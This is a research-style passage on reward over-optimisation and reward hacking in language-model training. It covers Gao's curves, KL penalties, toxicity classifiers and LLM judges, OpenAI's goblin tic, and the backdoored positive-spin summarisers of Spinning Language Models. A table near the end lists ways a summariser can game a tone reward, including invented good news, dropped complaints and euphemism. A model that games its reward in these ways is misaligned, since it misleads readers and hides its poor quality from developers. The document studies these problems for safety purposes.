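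In both cases the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold score if distance is the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL. Each formula has two fitted constants, here called a and b. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.) The starting model scores zero. Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives the position of the peak:

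| Method | Gold score | Distance d at the peak | Gold score at the peak | Distance d at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d · (a − b · d) | a / 2b | a² / 4b | a / b |
| Reinforcement learning | d · (a − b · log d) | exp(a/b − 1) | b · exp(a/b − 1) | exp(a/b) |

The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. If a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, values chosen for easy arithmetic, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which means a KL divergence of 4 nats and n of about 147. At 16 nats the gain is gone, and beyond that the output is worse than the original model's. The gain always disappears at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

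A developer without access to the gold score sees only the proxy score rising and can't tell from that curve where the gold score peaks. To find the peak, they have to measure quality another way, with human raters or a judge that wasn't used to compute the reward.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance.

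Two results from Gao and colleagues complicate the use of KL divergence as a safety gauge. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a limit that is safe for one method may be too strict or too loose for the other. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping early, because it kept the model closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They caution that this second result may depend heavily on their training settings.

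Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to different versions of Goodhart's law. In the regressional version, the proxy is true quality plus random noise, so choosing high scores selects partly for luck. If noise and quality vary equally, about half of any increase in the proxy reflects better quality. Quality still rises, though more slowly than the score, so this kind of noise can't explain the fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal version, in which covariate shift breaks the link between proxy and quality. The "easily easily easily" model is an extreme example of this version.

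None of the curves comes from a sentiment reward, and they may not carry over to one. Gao's proxies had learned to predict the gold reward, so gold scores could be expected to improve at first. A sentiment classifier hasn't learned to predict faithfulness. If the gold standard is faithfulness to an angry review, quality may not rise even at first, just as the chance of a faithful summary in the leaking-kettle example only falls as β shrinks. For cheerful reviews, a rise followed by a fall is more plausible. The average curve over both kinds of review could take almost any shape, depending on how many customers were angry.

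### Later work on the curves

Gao's gold reward was itself a model, so it is unclear whether human preferences would show the same pattern. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes a check that Bai and colleagues made in 2022. They split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. This confirms the divergence between a training score and an independent one, though the independent score still came from a model trained on similar data.

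The pattern also appears in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fits well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the objective for answer length didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Similarly, blocking one overused word or ending in a model trained on a sentiment reward could leave the rest of the problem in place.

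In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) explain why gains should grow with the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For large n, the best of n random answers is on average about σ · √(2 log n) better than the mean, and always picking it gives a KL divergence of about log n. If the KL divergence is limited to K, the gain can therefore be at most σ · √(2K).

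The amount of preference data sets a second ceiling. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and in this simplified model they carry no information about any others, so training can't beat picking the best of those 2M. Putting both limits together, Aouad and colleagues prove that

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A KL budget much above the logarithm of the data buys nothing and risks over-optimisation. To double the useful budget, a developer has to roughly square the number of comparisons, for example from 5,000 to 25 million (if p is 1).

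The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve in √(log M) explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score, although a plain logarithm did about equally well for the smallest proxies. The result still needs to be tested with human preferences and real training, because the labels came from the gold model and the experiments selected and reweighted sampled answers without training a language model. The bound also describes only a gain that levels off, not the fall in the gold score.

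Other work has revised the finding that a KL penalty amounts to early stopping. Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, which Gao and colleagues did not see. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that resetting the reference model worked better than using a low β from the start or lowering β gradually, although lowering it gradually did better than keeping it fixed. The paper's explanation is that a penalty measured from the latest reference keeps the model near text that the reward model already judges accurately, whereas a falling β does not. In a summarisation test, training longer between resets also gave a higher gold score for the same KL divergence, so distance alone doesn't determine quality.

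*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) raises a more basic objection to the KL penalty. If a reward model occasionally gives a text an absurdly high score by mistake, a language model could raise its average reward by writing such texts very rarely and otherwise behaving as before. This adds little KL divergence. If extreme errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), the average reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero and true quality doesn't improve. The paper concedes that actual training may well not end up there, since other solutions score just as highly.

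When the reward is a classifier's probability, which can't exceed 1, no single text can make up for thousands of ordinary ones. Log odds have no such limit in principle, although even the gibberish in the 2019 experiment reached only about 8. A bounded reward can still be gamed in ordinary ways, as in the leaking-kettle example, where the reward was between 0 and 1.

### A list of emotions

Two cases from 2026 involve rewards similar to a positivity reward. In the first, *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in video clips. The model can use any words, so the scoring metric has to treat words like "joyful" and "happy" as close in meaning. It groups emotion words using emotion wheels (diagrams that arrange related emotions together) and compares the groups with those in human labels.

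The metric ignores synonyms, so a second word for the same emotion costs nothing, while each additional word is another chance to match a label. When Lian and colleagues used the metric as the reward, the model began to produce long lists of emotion words. Their remedy was to multiply the reward by a length penalty whenever the model listed more words than the human labels did. They tried three versions, with m for the number of words the model listed and k for the number of labels:

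- **P₁** = 1 / (m − k + 1)
- **P₂** = k / m
- **P₃** = log k / log m

If a clip has three labels and the model lists nine words, P₁, P₂ and P₃ leave 14%, 33% and 50% of the reward, respectively. P₃ is the mildest here, but if there is only one label, log k is zero and any longer list gets no reward. All three penalties stopped the long lists. P₁, the strictest, also caused the reward to deteriorate during training, so Lian and colleagues recommend P₂ or P₃.

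The penalties lowered the model's score only slightly, from 68.39 to 67.60 with P₁, 67.79 with P₂ and 68.05 with P₃. Repeated runs varied by up to about a third of a point, so the long lists had raised the score by less than a point, if at all. Reward hacking can evidently make output much worse to read for a negligible gain in score when the reward doesn't penalize it.

One side effect of training persisted even with a length penalty. The model scored slightly lower on four tests of plain sentiment analysis than its predecessor, which had no reinforcement learning (79.4 against 81.3 on one test). Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to the model using more specific emotional terms where "positive" or "negative" would do.

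As with a positivity reward, the score responded to the presence of emotional words, and the model learned that adding more was safe. But this reward compared the output with human labels for the same clip, so a model that called a furious speaker delighted would lose points, whereas a sentiment classifier given only a summary would reward the equivalent mistake. The loophole was also unusually easy to close, because the researchers knew the metric's exact rule and could count the extra words. The extra cheerfulness in "could seal a little better" can't be counted in the same way.

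### The goblins

The second case reached the public through ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the model's habit of using metaphors about goblins and other creatures to a reward for tone. ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, including a "Nerdy" one whose instructions called for playful language. OpenAI had trained its models with a reward for following that style, and the reward turned out to favour these metaphors.

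After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when the words had become more common. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so it used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the data sets it audited, the Nerdy reward scored the outputs containing either word higher.

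The habit also spread beyond the setting that OpenAI had rewarded. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which some playful outputs that scored well contained the word, and the model then used it more often. Later supervised fine-tuning reused the model's own outputs as examples. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

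OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI gave its coding tool, Codex, a written instruction instead. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and barred talk of such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

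This case closely resembles a positivity reward. OpenAI wanted a certain tone, the reward gave extra credit to words that went with it, and the model used those words more and more. The evidence for the cause is better than in the wedding story because OpenAI examined the reward itself. However, it published only summary figures and reported no experiment that retrained the model without the reward. If positivity spreads in the same way, a shop that rewards cheerful language only in its advertising could also end up with cheerful summaries of complaints.

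Unlike the positive wording in the summaries, the goblins mostly left the content unchanged. An explanation of a software bug that mentions a goblin can still be correct, whereas "a firm returns policy" hides a refused refund. The goblins were also easy to spot, because users and employees noticed the odd word and OpenAI could search for it. Words such as "smart-looking" and "firm" are common in honest reviews, so a search for them would mostly turn up innocent uses, and a reader would have to compare the summary with the source to notice a problem.

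## What does a low toxicity score fail to show?

For years the usual toxicity classifier was Jigsaw's Perspective API. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive people out of a conversation.

Jigsaw presents the score as a probability, so if a comment scores 0.8, about eight readers in ten should find it toxic. The score doesn't measure how badly the comment would upset them. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, warn that a text scoring 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one scoring 0.5, but not more severe. A mild swear word that nearly everyone finds rude can therefore outscore a much crueller remark that divides readers. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, used a language model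 to rate toxicity mainly for this reason. People can also imply harmful things without using toxic words, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, report that Perspective systematically missed such hate speech.

Hartmann and colleagues also dispute that the score can be used as a probability. Jigsaw normalised it on a data set that was half toxic, but almost no real collection of text has that proportion. Under an even split, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is toxic. If only 1% of the texts are toxic, the same score means odds of 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. Reward training can still proceed because it needs only differences between scores, but an average score of 0.1 is hard to translate into a number of offended readers.

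### From score to reward

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used Perspective directly as a reward model. They trained GPT-2 with PPO and a KL penalty to continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentences from the web that tend to draw toxic continuations. Writing P(y) for the Perspective score of an output y, their whole-text reward was

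r(y) = 1 − P(y)

The model received it once, at the end of the output. For a sentence-level version, they queried the API after every sentence and rewarded the fall in the score since the previous one:

r_j = P(y₁ … y_{j−1}) − P(y₁ … y_j)

Adding up these sentence rewards cancels the intermediate scores and leaves the score of an empty text minus P(y). This differs from the whole-text reward only by a constant, so the two versions have the same optimal model if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The sentence-level reward mainly helps the model learn faster, because it shows where the score went up.

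Suppose a three-sentence output has a toxicity score of 0.05 after a harmless opening, 0.70 after an insult and 0.55 after a friendly closing remark. (The numbers are invented, and an empty text scores 0.) Each sentence's reward is the amount by which it lowers the score, so the rewards are −0.05, −0.65 and +0.15. The closing remark is rewarded although the insult is still there, and it raises the whole-text reward by the same 0.15. The model would get a higher reward by leaving out the insult, but once it has written the insult, it can still recover some of the lost reward by adding pleasant words.

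A length limit could open a simpler loophole. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of an input, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say its documentation omitted. Anything a model wrote after that point would not have affected the reward. Wu and colleagues capped outputs at 48 tokens, so the limit probably never affected them, but if a developer had used the same reward for page-long answers, it would have depended only on the opening paragraph.

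Wu and colleagues sampled four outputs per prompt, took the highest Perspective score and averaged it over prompts. The average was 0.192 for the original GPT-2, 0.130 after training with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with the sentence-level reward. The text stayed fluent, with a perplexity of 9.77 after sentence-level training, against 9.58 before training. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model. Two methods that steer a model's word choice without reward training had perplexities above 22.

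Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score, and nobody rated the outputs for toxicity. The experiment therefore shows that PPO can greatly lower a toxicity score without ruining the prose. Readers would probably have found the outputs less offensive too, since the score roughly follows human judgement on ordinary text, but nobody checked whether the outputs improved as much as the score did.

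### What people thought of detoxified text

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind had made that comparison two years earlier, using filtering and steering rather than training models with a reward. Their models are now outdated, but few studies have collected human ratings on this question so carefully.

Their standard model had 1.4 billion parameters and learned from C4, a large collection of web text. They tried three interventions:

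- **Filtering the training data.** They removed documents with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents.
- **Filtering the output.** The model wrote up to four continuations, stopping as soon as one scored below 0.01 on a separate toxicity classifier. If none did, the program kept the lowest-scoring one.
- **Steering.** A method called PPLM adjusted the model's internal state during writing, in the direction that a small classifier associated with less toxic text.

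The training thresholds were very low. Jigsaw told VentureBeat that most Perspective users set theirs between 0.7 and 0.9 (*How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*).

For the automatic test, each model generated 25 continuations of every prompt, and a prompt counted against the model if at least one continuation scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Some runs used no prompt.

| Model | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
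|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16% | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 4% | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 1% | 31% | 5% |
| Steering | 5% | 76% | 25% |
| All three together | 0% | 8% | 1% |

The best earlier result was 49% on toxic prompts and 17% on non-toxic ones, and the combination reduced these figures by factors of 6 and 17, respectively. Because the scores were now so close to zero, Welbl and colleagues wrote that they had perhaps exhausted the metric's usefulness, and they turned to human raters.

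Forty-nine people judged whether continuations added to the toxicity of their prompts. They rated 300 continuations from each model, with at least three people rating each one. Continuations with high toxicity scores had become so rare that the researchers included extra ones and then weighted the results to compensate. The raters' agreement was only fair (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect), similar to earlier studies of toxicity.

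People also judged the detoxified models less toxic, so detoxification did more than fool the classifier. The models' average human ratings mostly fell along with their average Perspective scores. A smaller test used tweets as prompts and rated toxicity on a scale where 1 would mean that every rater called every continuation toxic. The strictest training filter reduced the average human rating from 0.11 to 0.02 for tweets in African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for tweets in white-aligned English, though these figures are rough because each setting had only 100 samples.

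Among continuations that still scored above 0.75, the average Perspective score stayed around 0.85 however strong the intervention, while the average human rating fell to nearly zero. After strong detoxification, raters considered most of these texts harmless, though Welbl and colleagues don't give the exact share. The samples were also small, with only three continuations left above 0.75 when all three interventions were combined.

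The toxicity scorer mistakenly gives some harmless text high scores. One model with both filters produced a description of a Belgian-style ale that scored 0.90 and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons that scored 0.95. More troubling mistakes involve the word "gay", which appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% after the strictest training filter. One of the researchers read 50 such texts and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

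### Why the remaining alarms were mostly false

Most of a toxicity classifier's flags can become wrong after detoxification, even if the classifier itself doesn't change. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 1,000 of a model's 10,000 outputs are toxic, it flags 900 of them and 90 harmless ones, so 91% of its flags are right. If detoxification leaves only 20 toxic outputs, it flags 18 of them and about 100 harmless ones, so 85% of its flags are wrong. The share of wrong flags rises whenever an intervention reduces toxic text by a larger proportion than the harmless text that the classifier misjudges.

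A developer who keeps lowering the score from there will mostly remove texts about beer, bassoons and gay people. The score is therefore a poor guide to further progress, though it guided earlier progress well. It can still partly rank the outputs of a single detoxified model. Across all the rated texts, the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the raters' fell from 0.49 for the standard model to 0.17 with both filters, but returned to 0.49 when steering was added. Agreement fell most, and most consistently, among texts with high Perspective scores.

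False alarms are also less dangerous in a reward than the opposite error, a good score for a bad text, which the cheerful kettle summary depends on. Welbl and colleagues found little sign of that opposite error. Their raters also read many continuations with low toxicity scores, and the average human toxicity ratings would not have fallen as they did if the interventions had produced a lot of abuse that the classifier missed.

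Two features of the study limit how far that reassurance applies to reward training. First, the raters used Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, so both they and the classifier would count calm but false medical advice as non-toxic. Second, the output filter selected only weakly among outputs. By the best-of-n formula, always picking the best of four samples shifts a model's output by only about 0.64 nats, and this filter often stopped before drawing four. Reward training can shift a model much further, toward wordings that an unmodified model would hardly ever produce in four tries.

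### The cost to minority dialects and identity terms

The false alarms had a pattern, and a model that learns from a classifier can learn it. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 in four ways: fine-tuning it on non-toxic text, steering it with PPLM, steering it with a second language model (GeDi), and keeping the least toxic of ten samples. They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets written by people. Higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less well.

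Steering with PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before detoxification, the model's perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on white-aligned English, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues increased the strength of GeDi. Part of the general increase in perplexity probably came from using classifiers trained on news comments to judge tweets, but that alone would not explain why it rose so much more for some groups' language.

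Crowdworkers then compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from ordinary GPT-2. All four methods made the text less toxic, but the detoxified continuations strayed from the topic, and more so when the prompt was in African-American English. One detoxified model continued a prompt about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman with a remark about being from Michigan.

Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the labels in the training data. Toxic labels are more common on text that contains identity terms. They are also more common on text in African-American English, because crowdworkers who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse. Models trained on these labels will tend to avoid both. Xu and colleagues expect the same problem when developers control sentiment, because sentiment data sets also have racial biases, but they did not test this.

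A toxicity reward would pass the same bias on to the language model. Suppose a harmless sentence scores 0.4 because it mentions that someone is gay, and the same sentence scores 0.1 without the mention. By the ratio formula from the leaking-kettle example, with β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the version without the mention, relative to the other, by e³, or about 20. The average toxicity score would improve even though the model's output was no less insulting.

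An overall measure of language quality can easily miss this. Welbl and colleagues did find some general damage, since their most strictly filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered one with a third of its parameters. Human raters, however, noticed hardly any difference in grammar or comprehensibility. The researchers also proved that an output filter can do great harm to one topic while barely affecting the usual measure, the loss (the average negative log probability per token). Suppose the filter accepts any text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered model then gives each text at least ε times its original probability, so for a text of n tokens

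increase in loss per token ≤ ln(1/ε) / n

Suppose a filter rejects all but one in 100 million texts that mention female actors. The model would practically never write about them, yet its loss per token on a 100-token text could rise by at most 0.18, compared with a loss of about 2.4 for the standard model on ordinary web text. The limit is this low because filtering adds only one penalty per text, which the measure averages over every token. So although a large increase in loss for some group is evidence of bias, a small increase doesn't rule it out.

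### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access to Perspective in February 2026 and will close the service on 31 December. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and reduced demand for a standalone tool, and offers users no direct help with moving to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 61 of them, researchers used it to evaluate language models, and in 29 to filter training data. Hartmann and colleagues describe a circular process in which researchers used Perspective to select training text, label examples and then evaluate the finished models. A model that had inherited Perspective's errors scored well because Perspective made the same errors when scoring it. Welbl and colleagues partly avoided this by using a separate classifier to filter outputs, but that classifier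 was trained on comments labelled in much the same way, and they still used Perspective to filter training data.

The old scores are also hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained its toxicity classifier without version numbers or a full list of changes. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark also changed. Some of the apparent progress between an older paper and a newer one may therefore come from changes to the classifier.

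After Perspective's closure, nobody will be able to repeat the measurements by Welbl, Wu and their colleagues. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 data sets, which will let researchers compare a new classifier with Perspective. But these scores don't cover new text, so researchers can't use them as a reward or to test a new model's output.

The position paper finds fault with all of the replacements, though it didn't test any of them. Detoxify, the most popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and uses Jigsaw's concept of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service uses a model name that always points to the latest version, so it too could change without notice. Newer "guard" models let developers write their own definition of harm into a prompt, which helps with context, but two developers' scores can't be compared unless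 both publish their prompts. For new evaluations, the paper recommends human labels where possible.

### Language models as toxicity judges

Many researchers have already switched to asking a general-purpose language model how toxic a text is. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared ten such models' ratings of 521 sentences with human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7. They tried each model with several prompts and rating scales. On average, a language model's mean rating differed from the human mean by 0.16 points, whereas Perspective's was 0.82 points too low and Detoxify's was 1.03 points too low.

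The comparison is a little unfair to the classifiers because Vaugrante and Hagendorff rescaled the classifiers' probabilities to compare them with human ratings of how toxic each sentence was. A sentence that 30% of readers would call toxic is not necessarily 30% of the way up a severity scale. Still, language models can at least rate severity, which Perspective never did, though their ratings depend on how the question is asked. Changing the rating scale alone could shift a judge's average by up to 0.93 points, mostly because judges rated too harshly on a scale from −3 to 3. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35%.

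Language models that judge toxicity well may be worse at noticing lost meaning. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) tested systems that rewrite abusive text in nine languages. Language models agreed with people about toxicity at least as well as a dedicated classifier did in every language except Chinese. But a dedicated similarity measure was better in six of the languages at checking whether the rewrite kept the original content. A developer who replaces every metric with one language model could therefore measure toxicity more accurately but weaken the check on meaning.

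Judges also flag harmless texts and miss hateful ones. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that a language model gave the same label as people to 86.4% of texts in an existing hate-speech collection. On 900 newly generated texts, it wrongly flagged 58 as hateful and missed 19 that people considered hateful. If the judge supplied the reward in training, a model could learn to write texts like those 19, because they would score well despite being hateful.

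A model can agree fairly well with human raters overall and still make errors that depend on wording. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million news comments with human labels. Among comments that people had called non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven language models in the study overflagged non-toxic comments with second-person words to some degree.

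This changed what a researcher would conclude about online arguments. People address each other more as a discussion gets deeper, so Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply. The human labels showed a fall of 0.12 points per level. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise. Yue and Vance also proved that checking overall agreement would not have prevented the mistake. A judge could score 0.9 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, and flag exactly as many comments as people did, yet still produce any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level.

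Yue and Vance didn't use any of these judges as a reward. If someone did, a model could earn a better score by writing "customers should check the handle" instead of "you should check the handle", even though the warning would be just as polite and accurate. It is uncertain how strong the effect would be in a chatbot, because they did not find the bias when Haiku judged conversations between people and chatbots.

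## What forms does the gaming take in summaries?

A model that continues a story can raise its positivity score by making something pleasant happen. A summariser has less freedom because the source fixes the content. The kettle review from the first section contains only complaints, so no faithful summary of it can be positive. A summary that scores well must differ from a faithful one in its wording, its selection of details or its invented content.

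The table lists seven ways to game the reward when summarizing that review, which reports a broken handle, a burn and three ignored emails. Some rows mention a neutrality reward, which is a score for the absence of sentiment. The last column includes only evidence from rewards for tone.

| Form | Example | Rewards that invite it | Evidence under such a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added praise | "The handle of this handsome kettle broke on day two and burned the buyer, and support ignored three emails." | Positivity | Seen in summarisers trained to be positive |
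| Euphemism | "The handle came away early, the buyer felt some heat, and support has yet to reply." | Positivity, non-toxicity | Isolated samples |
| Dropped complaints | "The buyer boiled water in the kettle and wrote to support about the handle." | Positivity, non-toxicity | None, follows from the argument |
| Good news first | "The kettle boils water, but the handle broke and burned the buyer, and support never replied." | Positivity, if the classifier is sensitive to order | None, follows from the argument |
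| Neutral paraphrase | "The buyer reports a detached handle, a burn and three unanswered emails, and does not recommend the kettle." | Neutrality, positivity, non-toxicity | One sample under a neutrality reward |
| Invented good news | "The handle broke and burned the buyer, but support apologised and sent a new kettle." | Positivity | Probably seen in summarisers trained to be positive |
| Vague or near-empty text | "A customer describes a kettle." | Non-toxicity, neutrality | None, but seen under other rewards |

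A non-toxicity reward has little effect on this review, because "the handle broke and burned the buyer" contains no insults. It matters when the source is abusive, for example if the customer had called the support staff useless idiots. A summary that repeated the remark would score badly, and the model could raise its score by softening the anger, leaving it out or writing almost nothing. Adding praise or an invented refund would barely raise the score further, because inoffensive text already scores close to the maximum.

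Putting good news first is the most doubtful form of gaming. The simple classifier from the second section, which adds up a weight for each word, gives the same score whatever the order. A classifier that processes words in context may respond to order, but it could just as well score good news higher at the end, because the part of a sentence after "but" often gives the overall judgment. Good news at the start would reliably raise the score if the classifier ignored everything after a certain length, as Perspective did, but most summaries are too short for that to matter.

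### Summarisers trained to be positive

The best evidence for added praise and invention comes from researchers who deliberately trained biased summarisers. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) studied how a propagandist might use such a model. They trained summarisers to write positive summaries of any text that mentioned a chosen name, and ordinary summaries of everything else. Their training objective combined a sentiment classifier's score and a measure of agreement with human-written summaries. The method differs from the PPO loop but creates similar pressure, because the text has to score well on the classifier while staying close to what an ordinary summariser would write.

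The quality measure is ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. The table compares the original models with the biased ones on texts that contained the chosen name.

| Source texts | Summaries classed as positive | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 41.2% → 65.3% | 41.7 → 40.2 |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 42.7% → 54.3% | 42.2 → 40.8 |
| Chat dialogues | 52.3% → 75.8% | 48.0 → 46.5 |
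| Patents | 83.6% → 91.7% | 40.1 → 39.9 |
| News from 38 publishers | 48.9% → 51.3% | 38.6 → 35.0 |

The sentiment figures come from the same classifier that guided the training, so they probably flatter the method. Even so, about a third of the BBC summaries were still not positive. One reason, according to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, is that some texts are inherently negative, and no summary of them can be both coherent and positive. (The other is that the effect depended on where the name appeared in the article.)

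Their other experiments fit the idea that the source text limits how far a model can slant its output. A model they trained to continue news text, with no source to summarise, went from 48.3% to 94.4% positive. Its two printed samples use "fantastic" seven times, including "fantastic protection measures" in a sentence about a horrific killing. In German-to-English translation, where the source determines nearly every word, slanting the output positive or negative reduced accuracy much more than it did in summaries. The BLEU score fell from 39.4 to 32.1. They suggest this is because changing one word of a short text can alter its meaning, though technical differences between the models may also have contributed.

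Two of the printed summaries show different forms of gaming. One reads "A badass lion has escaped from the Karoo National Park in South Africa." The model kept the escape and only added an admiring adjective. The other summarises an article about the waste heaps of old shale mines near the Scottish town of Livingston, and describes "a strong sense of optimism about the future". Neither the human-written summary nor the original model's summary mentions any optimism, so the model probably invented it. It also wrongly placed West Lothian on the River Clyde, which flows through Glasgow.

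The lion summary shows why ROUGE-1 hardly changes. The score is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in both summaries. The biased summary has 13 words, the human one has 20 (counting the "s" of "Africa's" separately), and they share 8. That gives 16/33, or 48.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Without "badass" the score would be 16/32, or 50, so the adjective lowered it by 1.5 points. The original model's summary of the same article scored lower still, at 47.6, because it contained other words that the human summary lacked. The summary with the optimism also scored higher than the original model's, 37.3 to 32.1.

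ROUGE is a poor guide to quality in other ways too. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two summaries was better and checked whether ROUGE scored the same one higher. It did about 57% of the time for summaries from models trained only on examples, and about 50% of the time, the same as guessing, for summaries from a model trained on human preferences. So a nearly unchanged ROUGE score doesn't show that the biased summaries were as good as the originals. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test whether readers believed the biased summaries, and they suggest user studies as future work.

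In one series of runs, they progressively reduced the training weight on agreement with the human summaries for texts that contained the name. The share of positive summaries rose from 50.5% to 74.5%, and ROUGE-1 fell from 39.9 to 33.7. With no weight on agreement, 100% of the outputs were positive and ROUGE-1 was 0.0. These outputs shared practically no words with the human summaries, so they almost certainly weren't summaries. Similarly, GPT-2 wrote "easily easily easily" in 2019 when it was trained without a KL penalty.

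### Softer and flatter wording

Softened wording is usually harder to notice than an adjective such as "badass". AI Office Hours' *Harnessing LLM Alignment*, a newsletter article introducing a workshop, describes a small experiment that used PPO to train FLAN-T5, an open model from Google, to summarise news. The reward combined a sentiment classifier's score for the neutral class with a score for grammar. Both scores rose slightly, and in a sample comparison the trained model used words like "announced" in place of words like "scrapped".

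If a summary reads "announced a scheme" when the government scrapped one, the reader learns the opposite of what happened, whereas "announced the end of the scheme" would be accurate. It is unclear from the article's description which of these the change resembled. One sample chosen by the author shows that a neutrality reward can go together with flatter verbs, but not that it regularly distorts the news.

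Neutral paraphrase is better documented under a reward for human preference. Krasitskii and colleagues trained two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, then measured how much the sentiment of the summaries varied. The variance was 0.210 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.121 after PPO with β at 0.1, and between 0.141 and 0.168 after DPO. As an example, they say the fine-tuned model might call a situation "deeply concerning", while the model trained on preferences gives a plain factual statement. Three annotators who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the PPO summaries more neutral, with an average rating of 2.1 against 3.4. ROUGE-L, a relative of ROUGE-1 based on the longest sequence of shared words, rose from 35.8 to 36.8.

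None of these rewards scored tone, so the experiment doesn't show what a sentiment reward would do. It is also unclear why the emotion faded. Krasitskii and colleagues mainly blame the KL penalty, because the variance fell from 0.184 to 0.073 as they raised the penalty's weight, β, from 0.05 to 0.2. But the penalty pulls the model toward the fine-tuned model, which had the highest variance of all, so raising β should have brought the emotion back.

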